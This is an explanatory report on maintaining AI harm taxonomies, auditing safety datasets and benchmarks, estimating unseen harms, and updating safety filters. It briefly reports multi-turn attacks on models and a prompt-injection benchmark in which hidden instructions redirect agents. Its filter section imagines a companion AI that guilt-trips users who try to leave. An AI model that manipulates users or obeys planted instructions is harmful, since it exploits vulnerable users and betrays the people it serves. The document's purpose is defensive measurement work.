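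The East German case also applies to language models. When a team replaces the model that labels its reports, this is like replacing all its human coders at once, even if no definition changes. The team should double-code a sample with the old and new models, just as it would for a new version of the taxonomy. It should also run the old model twice on the same sample to measure how much its answers vary between runs. A model's answers can vary this way, as they did in MIT's pilot, so some of the difference between the old and new models may be noise.

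### How AI taxonomies have handled new versions

Meta's Llama Guard, a series of downloadable filters, shows why category codes should not depend on position in a list. The filter reports a short code for the category that a text violates. In the third version, Meta inserted defamation in fifth place, which shifted the code for every later category by one.

| Code | Meaning in Llama Guard 2 | Meaning in Llama Guard 3 |
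|---|---|---|
| S5 | Specialized advice | Defamation |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
| S10 | Suicide and self-harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual content | Suicide and self-harm |

If a company stores only the codes and upgrades the filter in July, its chart for S10 will show suicide and self-harm before July and hate afterwards. Cimino warns against this kind of code reuse, and Meta could have avoided it by giving defamation the next free number.

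The model card describing each version lists its categories by name, so a careful user can write a crosswalk in a few minutes. But categories with the same name may have different definitions. Double coding would show whether they do, and users have to do it on their own texts because Meta released the models without their training data.

MLCommons made smaller changes to its list. Version 0.5 of its benchmark, from 2024, had 13 hazard categories, while *AILuminate* 1.0 has 12 and no separate category for elections. Anyone with records labeled as elections needs to know whether to move them to another category, such as specialized advice, or treat them as out of scope.

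Comparing scores between these versions would be unwise in any case, because version 0.5 tested only seven of its 13 categories and MLCommons presented it as a trial that nobody should use to judge a system's safety. Comparisons will matter more for future versions, since developers now cite their grades. MLCommons keeps many of its prompts secret to stop developers training on them, so outsiders can't relabel the full test. It could still publish how many prompts moved between each pair of categories without revealing the prompts.

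The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from published documents, comes closest to MedDRA's practice. It started in 2024 with 23 narrow risk types, and version 4 has 24. The new type, which covers risks from interactions between AI systems, is numbered 7.6 and follows 7.1 to 7.5. These numbers show the hierarchy, which Cimino advises against, but the old ones kept their meaning.

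MIT also publishes the coded entries, so a user can compare an entry's label in two versions. But an older entry about interacting systems may have received a different label before category 7.6 existed, so a rise in that category is informative only if someone has reread the older entries.

To help users follow a revision, an AI project should publish a change log, a crosswalk and a set of relabelled records. The change log records what the maintainer did and why. The crosswalk maps old categories to new ones, and users can check how well it works against the relabelled records. CDC's file of double-coded death records is a precedent. Researchers can use it to calculate ratios for the groups they study.

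### Splitting, merging and retiring a category

The following procedure combines these methods. It assumes that the dataset still contains the original text of each record.

1. Save a copy of the dataset and the taxonomy under the old version number. Each record should have its original text, its most specific code, the version, and the name of the person or model that assigned the code.
2. Write a crosswalk that gives every old category a destination, which may be one new category, several, or none.
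3. Draw a random sample that includes the difficult records, and have the same coders label it under both versions. They should not see the old labels while they assign the new ones.
4. Relabel the records that the crosswalk can't settle, and keep the old labels in a separate field.
5. Publish the change log, the crosswalk, the double-coded counts and both sets of labels. Mark the date of the change on every chart that crosses it.

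The amount of work depends mostly on the type of change.

| Change | What to do with the codes | Which old records to reread |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Retire the old code and create a new one for each part | All records in the old category, and a sample from its neighbours |
| Merge | Create a new code for the combined category and link the old ones to it | None |
| Retire | Close the code to new records and keep it readable | None, unless someone needs the old records under current categories |

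The self-harm case is a split. The remaining category is narrower than the old one, so it needs a new code even if it keeps the name "self-harm". Otherwise the same code would include disordered eating in one year and exclude it in the next.

Suppose the dataset has 3,000 records under the old category. If two people each spend two minutes on every record, relabelling takes 200 hours. Some cases of disordered eating may also be in a neighbouring category, such as medical advice, which has 5,000 records. Rereading them all would take another 333 hours, but a sample of 300 would take 20. If the sample contains three cases, there are probably about 50 in the whole category, and the team can decide whether finding them is worth the time.

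Merging categories takes almost no work because a program can do it. The program can also undo the merge, as long as the team keeps the specific codes under the merged category.

Retiring a category takes little work unless someone wants to reassign its records. The Reddit taxonomy's category for low-severity annoyances has nearly 100,000 posts, and one person would need about 3,300 hours to reread them at two minutes each. A language model could do it for far less money, judging by the low cost of the Reddit study. People would still have to check a sample of the new labels, and checking 400 posts would take one person about 13 hours.

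These estimates don't include retraining the filters that use the labels. They also suggest that a small team should split categories early, while each has only a few hundred records. If a team doesn't have the resources to relabel, it should end the old series and start a new one, with a visible gap between them. The gap is inconvenient for analysts, but less likely to mislead them than a continuous line that changes meaning partway through.

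## Measuring what a safety dataset leaves out

A team can revise its taxonomy carefully and still have a dataset with large gaps. Finding those gaps means checking, for each harm, whether the taxonomy names it, whether the dataset has enough sound examples of it, and whether those examples resemble real cases. Readers can check only the first of these from a published list of categories.

Suppose a team adds a category for emotional dependency and writes 1,000 prompts such as "I only want to talk to you, forever". A user who becomes dependent may instead send months of messages, none of them alarming by itself, and the dataset has no examples of such conversations.

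According to *AILuminate*, the MLCommons benchmark's official test has 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazards, which is enough to measure a failure rate of 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points. But that quota covers each hazard as a whole. If only 30 of the self-harm prompts were about disordered eating, the margin of error for that topic would be about 14 points.

There is less evidence that the prompts are realistic. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts, spread over four languages, and MLCommons compared the length of its prompts with that of real users' messages. These checks can catch prompts that sound artificial, but they can't show whether real users ask for the same things. The prompts represent naive users and users who know some simple tricks, but not expert attackers or long conversations.

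### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French data

A category may have many examples in English and none in another language. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent languages with few, some and many resources. They judged each dataset one language at a time, because the developers of a 14-language collection may have treated those languages very differently. This gave them 25 single-language slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

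For each slice, they filled in a form with 31 fields. The form records who wrote or translated the examples, how many there are, whether native speakers reviewed them, which harms the labels cover, and whether anyone can download the data. They checked the answers against the original paper, then the online description, and then the released files.

Opening the files showed that some of the data described was unavailable. The page for NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset of offensive posts, lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that doesn't exist. The paper on another dataset, TukaBench, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its makers have released only 300. A third Hausa dataset is available only on request, and its paper doesn't give its size. Onuoha and colleagues say they dropped NaijaOffens but still count it among the 25 slices, so a developer could obtain at most 24.

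The table shows where they found examples of six harms. "Native" means that people originally wrote the text in that language. "Adapted" means a translation that native speakers adjusted to their culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
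| Extremism | None | Native, but only incitement | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

Neither African language has any native data on self-harm or sexual content. This is the most worrying result, because people often talk about both subjects indirectly, and a prompt translated from English is unlikely to contain a Hausa speaker's euphemism for suicide.

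Swahili has native data on misinformation and French has none, because researchers built a Swahili dataset around an election, so a shortage of resources doesn't explain every gap in the table. The number of slices can also overstate how much separate data a language has. One Swahili dataset of 101,014 items merges three earlier collections, and another dataset in the audit relabels tweets from the same three, so adding up their sizes would count many tweets twice.

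Examples also have to be sound. UbuntuGuard used one procedure to translate policy documents and conversations into several African languages, and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones scored 66.37, but UbuntuGuard released both. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem was with formal documents in Hausa, not with Hausa in general. One native speaker per language had checked 20 pairs of texts.

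Onuoha and colleagues connect these gaps to how models behave. They cite a test in which a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful Swahili requests. By 2026, newer models had mostly stopped failing on single requests, but attacks spread over several turns still worked 42–71% of the time, depending on the model and language. The lack of data seems a plausible cause, since UbuntuGuard's synthetic conversations are the only multi-turn safety conversations in Hausa or Swahili that fit the audit's scope. A general weakness in multi-turn defences is at least as likely, because Onuoha and colleagues also report that these attacks work about as well in English, which has far more data.

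In the audit, one person graded each slice, nobody measured how often two graders would agree, and the search for datasets was not exhaustive. "None" therefore means only that the researchers found no such data.

### Matching labels by definition

The audited datasets use at least ten labelling schemes that don't match. One has three levels of hate, another only marks posts as offensive or not, and a third has 12 kinds of hazard. To compare them, Onuoha and colleagues defined each of their six harm categories. They counted a dataset's label as covering a harm only if the dataset's definition of that label fell within their definition of the harm, regardless of what the label was called.

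The MLCommons "hate" category shows why this rule is necessary. Its definition allows a response to demean people for their political affiliation, while Onuoha and colleagues' definition of hate speech includes attacks on political and communal groups. Someone who matched the two labels by name would assume that a dataset built on the MLCommons definition tests for such attacks.

The rule can also reduce apparent coverage. One Hausa dataset contains prompts about violence against a particular person. The audit doesn't count them as extremism, although they seem close to it, because its definition requires an ideological, organised or communal motive.

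A dataset label may cover more than one harm category. When a Hausa dataset's "offensive" label covered both hate speech and harassment, the researchers recorded it under both and noted the overlap. This is reasonable for an inventory, but it can make a category look better covered than it is. If nearly all the offensive posts were personal insults, the dataset would still count as covering hate speech. A team that needs to know how much hate speech the dataset contains should relabel a sample.

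The comparison leaves out labels that fit none of the six categories. For example, Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili tests of whether AI agents commit fraud or leak private information. The audit includes these tests but doesn't count them toward any of the six harms. The researchers kept every dataset's original labels, so a reader who disagrees with a match can redo it.

### Where safety benchmarks crowd together

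English benchmarks have more data but also concentrate on familiar problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 test known risks with prompts or triggers chosen in advance, 33 search for new examples of risks researchers already understand, and only two look for risks nobody has foreseen. Just 72 of the 210 document their own blind spots.

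Benchmarks on the same broad subject can also emphasise different harms. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts of five benchmarks by meaning and found six main clusters of harm. A benchmark from the company Gretel concentrated on privacy, while WildGuardMix emphasised self-harm. A developer who used only one of them could misjudge a model's safety. But prompt lengths also differed a lot between the benchmarks, which may have affected the clusters.

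The imbalance may be within a category. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, rates such questions on a five-level severity scale. In SafeScientist, an earlier benchmark, 76% of the questions are at the highest level, which *SciHazard* describes as catastrophic but mostly infeasible scenarios. Two other benchmarks lean towards the lower levels. Serious but achievable crimes get less attention than they should, although this conclusion also helps justify the paper's own benchmark, which fills that gap.

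Tests of AI agents have similar gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its records with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases. The cases cover only three of the registry's 12 types of deployment: 434 involve office assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. In every case, an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads. The benchmark could therefore test the version of the home-directory case with a planted instruction, but not the original, in which the agent chose the wrong folder on its own.

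Some benchmarks do cover such accidents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates the coverage of "tool misuse and unsafe actions" across current benchmarks as high. It also notes that benchmarks differ in which risks they cover and how they measure them, which helps explain why they reach contradictory conclusions. Two benchmarks that both cover unsafe actions may therefore not be interchangeable.

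Even a balanced benchmark doesn't show how often users will encounter a harm. To estimate this, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate or toxicity. At these rates, the model would fail to refuse a self-harm prompt about once in 91,000 queries and a hateful one about once in 15,000. This calculation assumes that the model refuses real harmful requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts.

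### Comparing lists with incident records

Incident records provide a check that is independent of the benchmarks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared incidents with the risks that developers mention in model cards, the short documents published alongside AI models. They collected 461,181 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered, so the presence of a risk section does not show that a card describes any risks.

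The remaining cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, and the researchers reduced these mentions to 2,863 distinct risks. They compared the developers' mentions with 967 risks from an early version of MIT's repository, which represents researchers' concerns, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions, 27% of incidents) and about technical failures and limitations (37% of mentions, 24% of incidents). The shares of mentions and incidents differed more in the other categories.

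| Risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both underestimate malicious use and misinformation. This is fair for developers, who can easily overlook what a criminal will do with a model that seems harmless in testing. But the percentages measure relative emphasis, and 4% of 37,401 mentions is still about 1,500. Some of those are too vague to use, such as one card's warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, political deepfakes or many other harms.

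Records based on news miss many slow harms, so the other two columns need not match the incident column. Researchers may be right to give environmental damage more weight. Developers also copy text from card to card, and the comparison counts the copies, so a sentence that many developers reused looks like a widespread concern.

Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository added nine published frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to over 1,700 categories (*Repository Update*, 2025). The repository sorts these into 24 narrow types, an average of about 70 entries per type, so the total is a poor measure of how many different harms it contains. Sorting all the frameworks' categories into the same types is more useful, because anyone can look up which types a particular framework leaves out.

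Two of the nine new frameworks are based on real incidents, one on 499 and the other on 135. That makes the repository more realistic but less independent of incident databases. If a harm now appears in both, one may be the source of the other's entry.

Broad categories also make lists look more alike than they are. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to company filings by type of risk, and acknowledged that comparing the text would have found fewer matches. A safety team should check whether any of its prompts resembles a given incident before it counts that incident as covered.

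### The chance that the next report is new

These comparisons can find only harms that appear on at least one list. Statisticians have a way to estimate how much is still unseen, even though they can't say what it is. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

$$\text{chance that the next report shows a new type} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

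Here $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of reports. Suppose a team has 500 reports, each describing one type of harm, and 40 types occur only once. The estimate is 40/500, or 8%.

This works because we can treat a report chosen at random from the 500 as one that hasn't arrived yet. It would be new to the team only if no other report described the same type, which is true of 40 of the 500.

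The 8% is a share of future reports, and it doesn't show how many types of harm are missing. A few fairly common types or thousands of very rare ones could produce the same figure.

The estimate assumes that each report is an independent random draw from the same population as future reports. Voluntary reports break this assumption. Duplicate reports make a harm type seen once count as seen twice, which makes the estimate too low. A product launch can introduce harms that were impossible when the team collected its data.

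The result also depends on how finely the team divides harms. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that counting paraphrases as separate types raises the number of types seen once. If 12 of the 40 types seen once were rewordings of types that other reports already described, the estimate would fall to 28/500, or 5.6%. Merging too many types can make the estimate too low. With only 12 broad categories, each would probably occur many times in 500 reports, and the estimate would then be zero, which can make a crude taxonomy look complete.

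In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the method to categories that have some examples but too few. They applied it to 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, and estimated that about 95% of cases belonged to diagnoses with fewer than five examples. A safety team could calculate the same figure for its harm categories, using a minimum number of examples that suits its purpose.

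Five hundred reports is a small sample for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites an error bound for the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any distribution of types. With 500 reports, the bound at 95% confidence is about 23 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 31%. The error will usually be much smaller, but lowering the bound to five points would take over 10,000 reports.

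Very small estimates need even more caution. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. An estimate of 0.1% could be several times too low, which matters if the unseen harm is a death.

### Good-Turing applied to coding agents

A developer testing a new agent has to decide when it has tested enough. Calculating the estimate after every session and stopping when it looks good is unsafe, because the estimate may be low by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

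The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new failure is below some threshold, such as 10%. The bettor gains a little whenever a session shows no new failure and loses more whenever a session shows one. If the chance were still above the threshold, the bettor would be unlikely ever to win a large amount, so large winnings are evidence that the chance has fallen below it.

One test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model described the failures, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 types. The true chance of finding a new type of failure fell slowly from about 15% to below 10%. With a 10% threshold and perfect labels, the method stopped after an average of 3,045 sessions. Another version needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

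A threshold of 10% is lenient here. Every failure is new at the start of testing, so the initial 15% is the share of sessions with any failure. A developer who stopped testing at 10% might have seen only a third of failures, weighted by how often they occur. However, the 538 types came from at most 1,033 failed sessions, an average of fewer than two per type. If the software often split one kind of failure into several, fewer kinds remained unseen than these figures suggest.

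Li and colleagues could check their method because they repeatedly drew sessions from a fixed collection, so they knew the right answer. Real users bring different tasks from testers, and the method can correct for that only if the developer knows how the tasks differ.

It also gives a spelling mistake and a deleted database the same weight. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each case by its consequences, but nobody can weight a harm that nobody has seen. Li and colleagues accept that no amount of sampling can rule out an extremely rare and damaging failure.

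### What two sources both missed

Capture-recapture estimates how many types exist in total. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects their inspectors overlooked. Suppose one source finds 60 types of harm, a second finds 40, and 20 types appear in both. The first source found half of the second source's types. If the sources are independent, the first probably found half of all types, so there are about 120:

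$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{20} = 120$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of types each source found, and $m$ is the number they share. Together the sources found 80 different types, so about 40 are in neither source. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, gives a total of about 118.

Independence means that finding a harm in one source makes it no more or less likely to be in the other. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. In each row, the sources still contain 60 and 40 types of harm, and only the overlap changes.

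| Types in both sources | Types found in all | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 240 | 150 |

Sources that copy one another or rely on the same material share too many types, which makes the estimate too low. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor have this problem because both collect news reports. A team using these two sources could easily conclude that it had found nearly everything.

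When sources specialise in different harms, they share too few types, which makes the estimated total too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an example from mathematics, in which a study searched for citations by label and by name. Authors normally use one or the other, so the overlap was small and the estimated total was too high. Expert lists and user complaints may also overlap too little, as the gaps between MIT's taxonomy and the Reddit one suggest.

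Some harms are also easier to notice than others in every source. Both sources then include the obvious harms and omit the subtle ones, which makes the estimated total too low. These errors can partly cancel out, but a team can't tell from the three counts whether they did.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents, using several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. In the main live test, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, though Theodoro set aside another 23. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one source couldn't see, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was almost as narrow as before.

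Theodoro also had trouble when matching records by what an action did instead of by an exact identification number. Harm types have no such number, so someone has to decide whether "dependency" in one list and "overreliance" in another are the same harm. A few of those decisions can change the estimate by dozens of types.

Theodoro cites other uses of the method on AI, including one that estimates how complete a language model's security audit is. None of this work estimates how many types of harm AI incident databases have missed. Until someone finds two sources that are close to independent, a team should publish a range based on several plausible overlaps and treat it as a reason to keep looking.

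### Sampling the residual category

A team can also look for missing categories by reading the reports its coders couldn't place. Suppose coders put 2,000 reports in "other". Two people read a random sample of 200 and find that 60 contain too little information to code, 90 should have gone in an existing category, and 50 describe a harm that has no category.

Each group needs a different response. The 90 misplaced reports suggest that the definitions were unclear or the coders were hurried. Suppose 14 of the 50 describe the same harm. That is 7% of the sample, so the full residual category probably contains about 140 such reports, plausibly between 70 and 210. The team can then decide whether this harm should have its own category.

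This test misses every report that a coder has forced into the nearest category. Rao and colleagues saw how large that problem can be when they sorted developers' risks under two taxonomies. An older one from Google DeepMind had no category for technical failures and limitations, and over 62% of the risks ended up under representation and toxicity, so checking for a large "other" category would not have revealed the gap. MIT's extended version had a category for technical failures and limitations, and only 44% of the risks went under discrimination and toxicity.

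The team should therefore sample its largest named categories too, and ask whether each report fits the definition without stretching it.

### Freezing a taxonomy at one date

Another test shows how quickly a taxonomy goes out of date. The team takes an old version, such as the one from 31 December 2024, and uses its definitions and coding rules to code incidents from 2026. Coders mark each incident as a clear fit, a forced fit or no fit.

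Suppose 240 of 300 new incidents fit clearly, 45 fit only by stretching a definition, and 15 don't fit at all. The old taxonomy then fails on 20% of them. Repeating the test with incidents from 2025 would show whether the failures built up gradually or came all at once, perhaps after companies began selling a new kind of agent. That would help the team decide how often to revise.

The forced fits are the most informative group. If coders had applied a July 2025 list to the posts that followed GPT-4o's withdrawal, they might have labelled nearly all of them "dependency". The list would then have looked adequate to anyone who counted only the reports that fit nowhere.

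Hindsight can bias the result. A coder who knows that a later version has a category for companion grief will notice that the old version lacks one, or may read companion grief into an old definition. A language model trained on recent text has the same problem. It's safer to use human coders who haven't seen the newer version, give them only the old documents, and include some older incidents to measure how often they report a forced fit anyway.

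Rao and colleagues' comparison of two taxonomies comes closest to this test, but it used model cards instead of later incidents. MIT or MLCommons could easily run the test with later incidents, since both have earlier versions of their lists.

### What a reference list can't reveal

A coverage score compares a dataset with a list of harms, so it can't count a harm missing from the list. A dataset with good examples of all 24 of MIT's risk types would score 100% but might still contain nothing about grief for a retired AI companion. Onuoha and colleagues' six categories leave out fraud, so a language could have no fraud data without getting a worse result in their table. Bennion and colleagues derived their clusters from five benchmarks, so a harm missing from all five could not form a cluster.

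Adding more lists of harms helps only if they draw on different sources. Ten taxonomies based on the same news stories may be less useful than one survey of people who stopped using a product. Good-Turing and capture-recapture can show that a list is incomplete without identifying what is missing, but they depend on harms that somebody could have reported. If users don't recognise a slow loss of confidence in their own judgement as a harm, it will never appear in the reports these methods use.

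A team that publishes a coverage score should therefore name the reference list and its version, and say who contributed to it. Others can check a claim like "covers 22 of the 24 types in version 4", but not "covers 92% of AI harms", because nobody knows how many AI harms there are.

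## Updating filters when the categories change

Adding a category to a taxonomy changes what a filter blocks only after someone updates the filter. How much work that takes depends on which of two designs the filter uses.

### Two ways to build a filter

A fixed-category filter learns its categories during training. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, developers collect thousands of examples and label them safe or unsafe under a written policy on what to block. The filter infers the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, without seeing the policy, so adding a category requires new examples and more training. Switching a category off is easier. Llama Guard, for example, lets users exempt any of its 14 categories without retraining, as Piao, Yan and colleagues note in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026).

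A policy-reading filter receives the policy together with the content every time it runs, so an operator can add a category by adding a paragraph to the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released for download in October 2025, works this way. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before its verdict, and developers can read those steps.

OpenAI recommends this design for new or changing harms, and for developers with too few examples to train on. It acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total for safety reasoning in some of its recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses a small, fast filter to pick out anything that might be relevant, and a reasoning model reviews only that.

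### A new rule about goodbyes

Suppose users of a companion app complain that the companion makes them feel guilty for logging off. The company's review panel agrees that this deserves its own category, "manipulative responses to a user who is leaving". (In the grief case, the company took the companion away. Here the user wants to go.)

Both designs first need a definition, such as "A response violates this rule if the user has said they want to end the chat, take a break or delete the app, and the response pressures them to stay through guilt, threats or claims of distress." The reply "Leaving already? I'll just sit here in the dark" would violate it. The filter has to check the user's message and the reply together, because the reply alone may not show that the user wanted to leave.

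The definition also has to exclude harmless messages that resemble manipulation. "I'll miss you, sleep well" is affectionate but lets the user go. "Deleting the app will erase your chats. Do you want a copy first?" delays the user for a good reason. The hardest case is a user whose goodbye suggests suicide. "Please don't go yet" may be the right reply to that person, even though it may be manipulative when the user only wants to sleep. Blocking it when a user may be suicidal could do serious harm, so the rule needs an explicit exception.

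The remaining work depends on the type of filter. To retrain a fixed-category filter, the team might collect 3,000 replies, half of them violations and half near-misses. If two people each spend 30 seconds on every reply, labelling takes 50 hours in total. Without the near-misses, the filter could learn to flag every sad goodbye. For a policy-reading filter, the team adds the definition, the exception and a few examples to the policy, which might take an afternoon.

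The team then needs to test both filters on labelled cases that appear in neither the training data nor the policy. Even though a filter that reads the policy doesn't require the team to collect training examples, they still need to collect test examples. They should report results for the suicide exception separately, because 20 such cases in a set of 800 would barely affect the overall score.

The team also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Suppose users say goodbye 100,000 times a day and the companion responds manipulatively to 1,000 of them.

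| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless replies flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 of 1,000 | 1,980 of 99,000 | 31% |
| High | 700 of 1,000 | 198 of 99,000 | 78% |

The low threshold makes sense if the app only replaces a flagged reply with a plain goodbye, provided the suicide exception works. If people have to review every flag, the high threshold is more practical.

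Fixed-category filters normally produce a score for each category, and policy-reading filters can too. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a filter from Alibaba that names the category in the first token of its answer. It uses the probability of that token as the score, so operators can set a different threshold for each category.

A confidence threshold that works on familiar data may not work on a new category. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) set a threshold meant to let their filter decide at least 80% of cases and pass the rest to a reviewer. On three unfamiliar tests, a version without special training for confidence decided only 34–42% of cases. With that training, it decided 73–78%, but was less accurate on the cases it decided. A company that had hired enough reviewers for 20% of its cases would have had about three times that many to review with the first version.

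The team should retest the old categories before releasing an updated filter. Retraining a fixed-category filter can shift its results for all of them, and adding a paragraph to the policy can change how a policy-reading filter applies the other paragraphs. The new version can then run for a week without blocking anything, so the team can compare its decisions with the old version's.

Policy text is so easy to edit that changes may go unrecorded. If someone adds a sentence to stop a false alarm, the count of manipulative goodbyes may fall the next day even though the companion hasn't changed. Each decision should therefore include the policy version, just as each coded report should include the taxonomy version.

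### How well filters apply unfamiliar rules

Most tests of this report F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It is low if either of them is low. The results below are on a scale from 0 to 100, and nearly all come from researchers testing their own filters.

In March 2026, Piao and colleagues tested image filters under changed policies. They used an image editor to make a safe version of each harmful image, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the roughly 120 images under five policies. They labelled none unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% unsafe under the strictest, which prohibited even a kiss.

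A model trained under the most permissive policy scored 0 on the other four, because that policy treats every image as safe and the model had learned to answer "safe". Training under the strictest policy did much less harm to the other scores. It raised the score on that policy from 70 to 84, lowered the score on the most permissive one from 47 to 41, and changed the other three by less than four points.

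QwenGuard-7B, an existing safety filter, averaged 33 across the five policies, while a general model of similar size with no extra safety training averaged 49. QwenGuard labelled a museum's revolver unsafe even though the policy allowed historical exhibits. When asked a multiple-choice question about traffic, it responded with a safety assessment. Training on one set of categories seems to have weakened its ability to follow instructions, which a filter needs in order to apply a written policy.

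The best version of the researchers' method averaged 49.43 and the general model averaged 48.68, a difference too small to mean much on 120 images. A filter that flagged every image would have scored about 74 under the strictest policy, more than either of them.

*SingGuard* (June 2026) tests changed rules on 2,000 cases, split into four groups of 500. The table compares its filter, using full reasoning, with a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

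| Usual label | Correct label under the test's rules | General model | Trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe, but only because of an added rule | 52% | 76% |
| Safe | Safe | 94% | 92% |
| Unsafe | Safe, because no rule in force covers it | 74% | 72% |
| Safe | Unsafe, because of an added rule | 38% | 57% |
| All cases | | 65% | 74% |

The last group of 500 is closest to the goodbye rule, since most safety policies would allow a clingy reply. The trained filter improved a lot on such cases but still missed 43% of them. Its training also used artificial rule changes of the same four kinds, so it may do worse on rules that real operators write.

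Full reasoning took 7.28 seconds per case, while a direct answer took 0.43 seconds. The extra time raised accuracy only from 72% to 74%. A hybrid that used reasoning only when confidence was low took 0.67 seconds and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain, so it is the better choice for a chat app.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (January 2026) tests two kinds of change separately. One test adds rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The other widens or narrows existing categories.

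| Model | Recall, added rules | Precision, added rules | Recall, changed categories | Precision, changed categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |

The Alibaba filter's F1 was 91 on the added rules and 75 on the changed categories, ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at 77 and 67. But the larger Qwen3 model, a general reasoning model not specially trained as a filter, beat both, with 95 and 77. The Alibaba filter's special training mainly made it faster, because it doesn't need to reason at length before it answers.

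With added rules, the filters missed some violations but raised almost no false alarms, whereas at least a third of every model's flags were wrong with changed categories. This suggests the company should make the goodbye rule a separate category instead of widening an old one such as emotional dependency. The evidence is modest, though, since rules for a shop may simply be more concrete.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). The larger model got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one got 43.6%. The general models they were built from scored about 32%, and OpenAI's internal version of the tool scored 52.2%.

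A filter can score low on these figures and still be fairly accurate on each policy. If it were right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, it would be right on all five only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so nobody can work out the accuracy for a single policy. But the calculation shows why the rules in a long policy need to be tested together.

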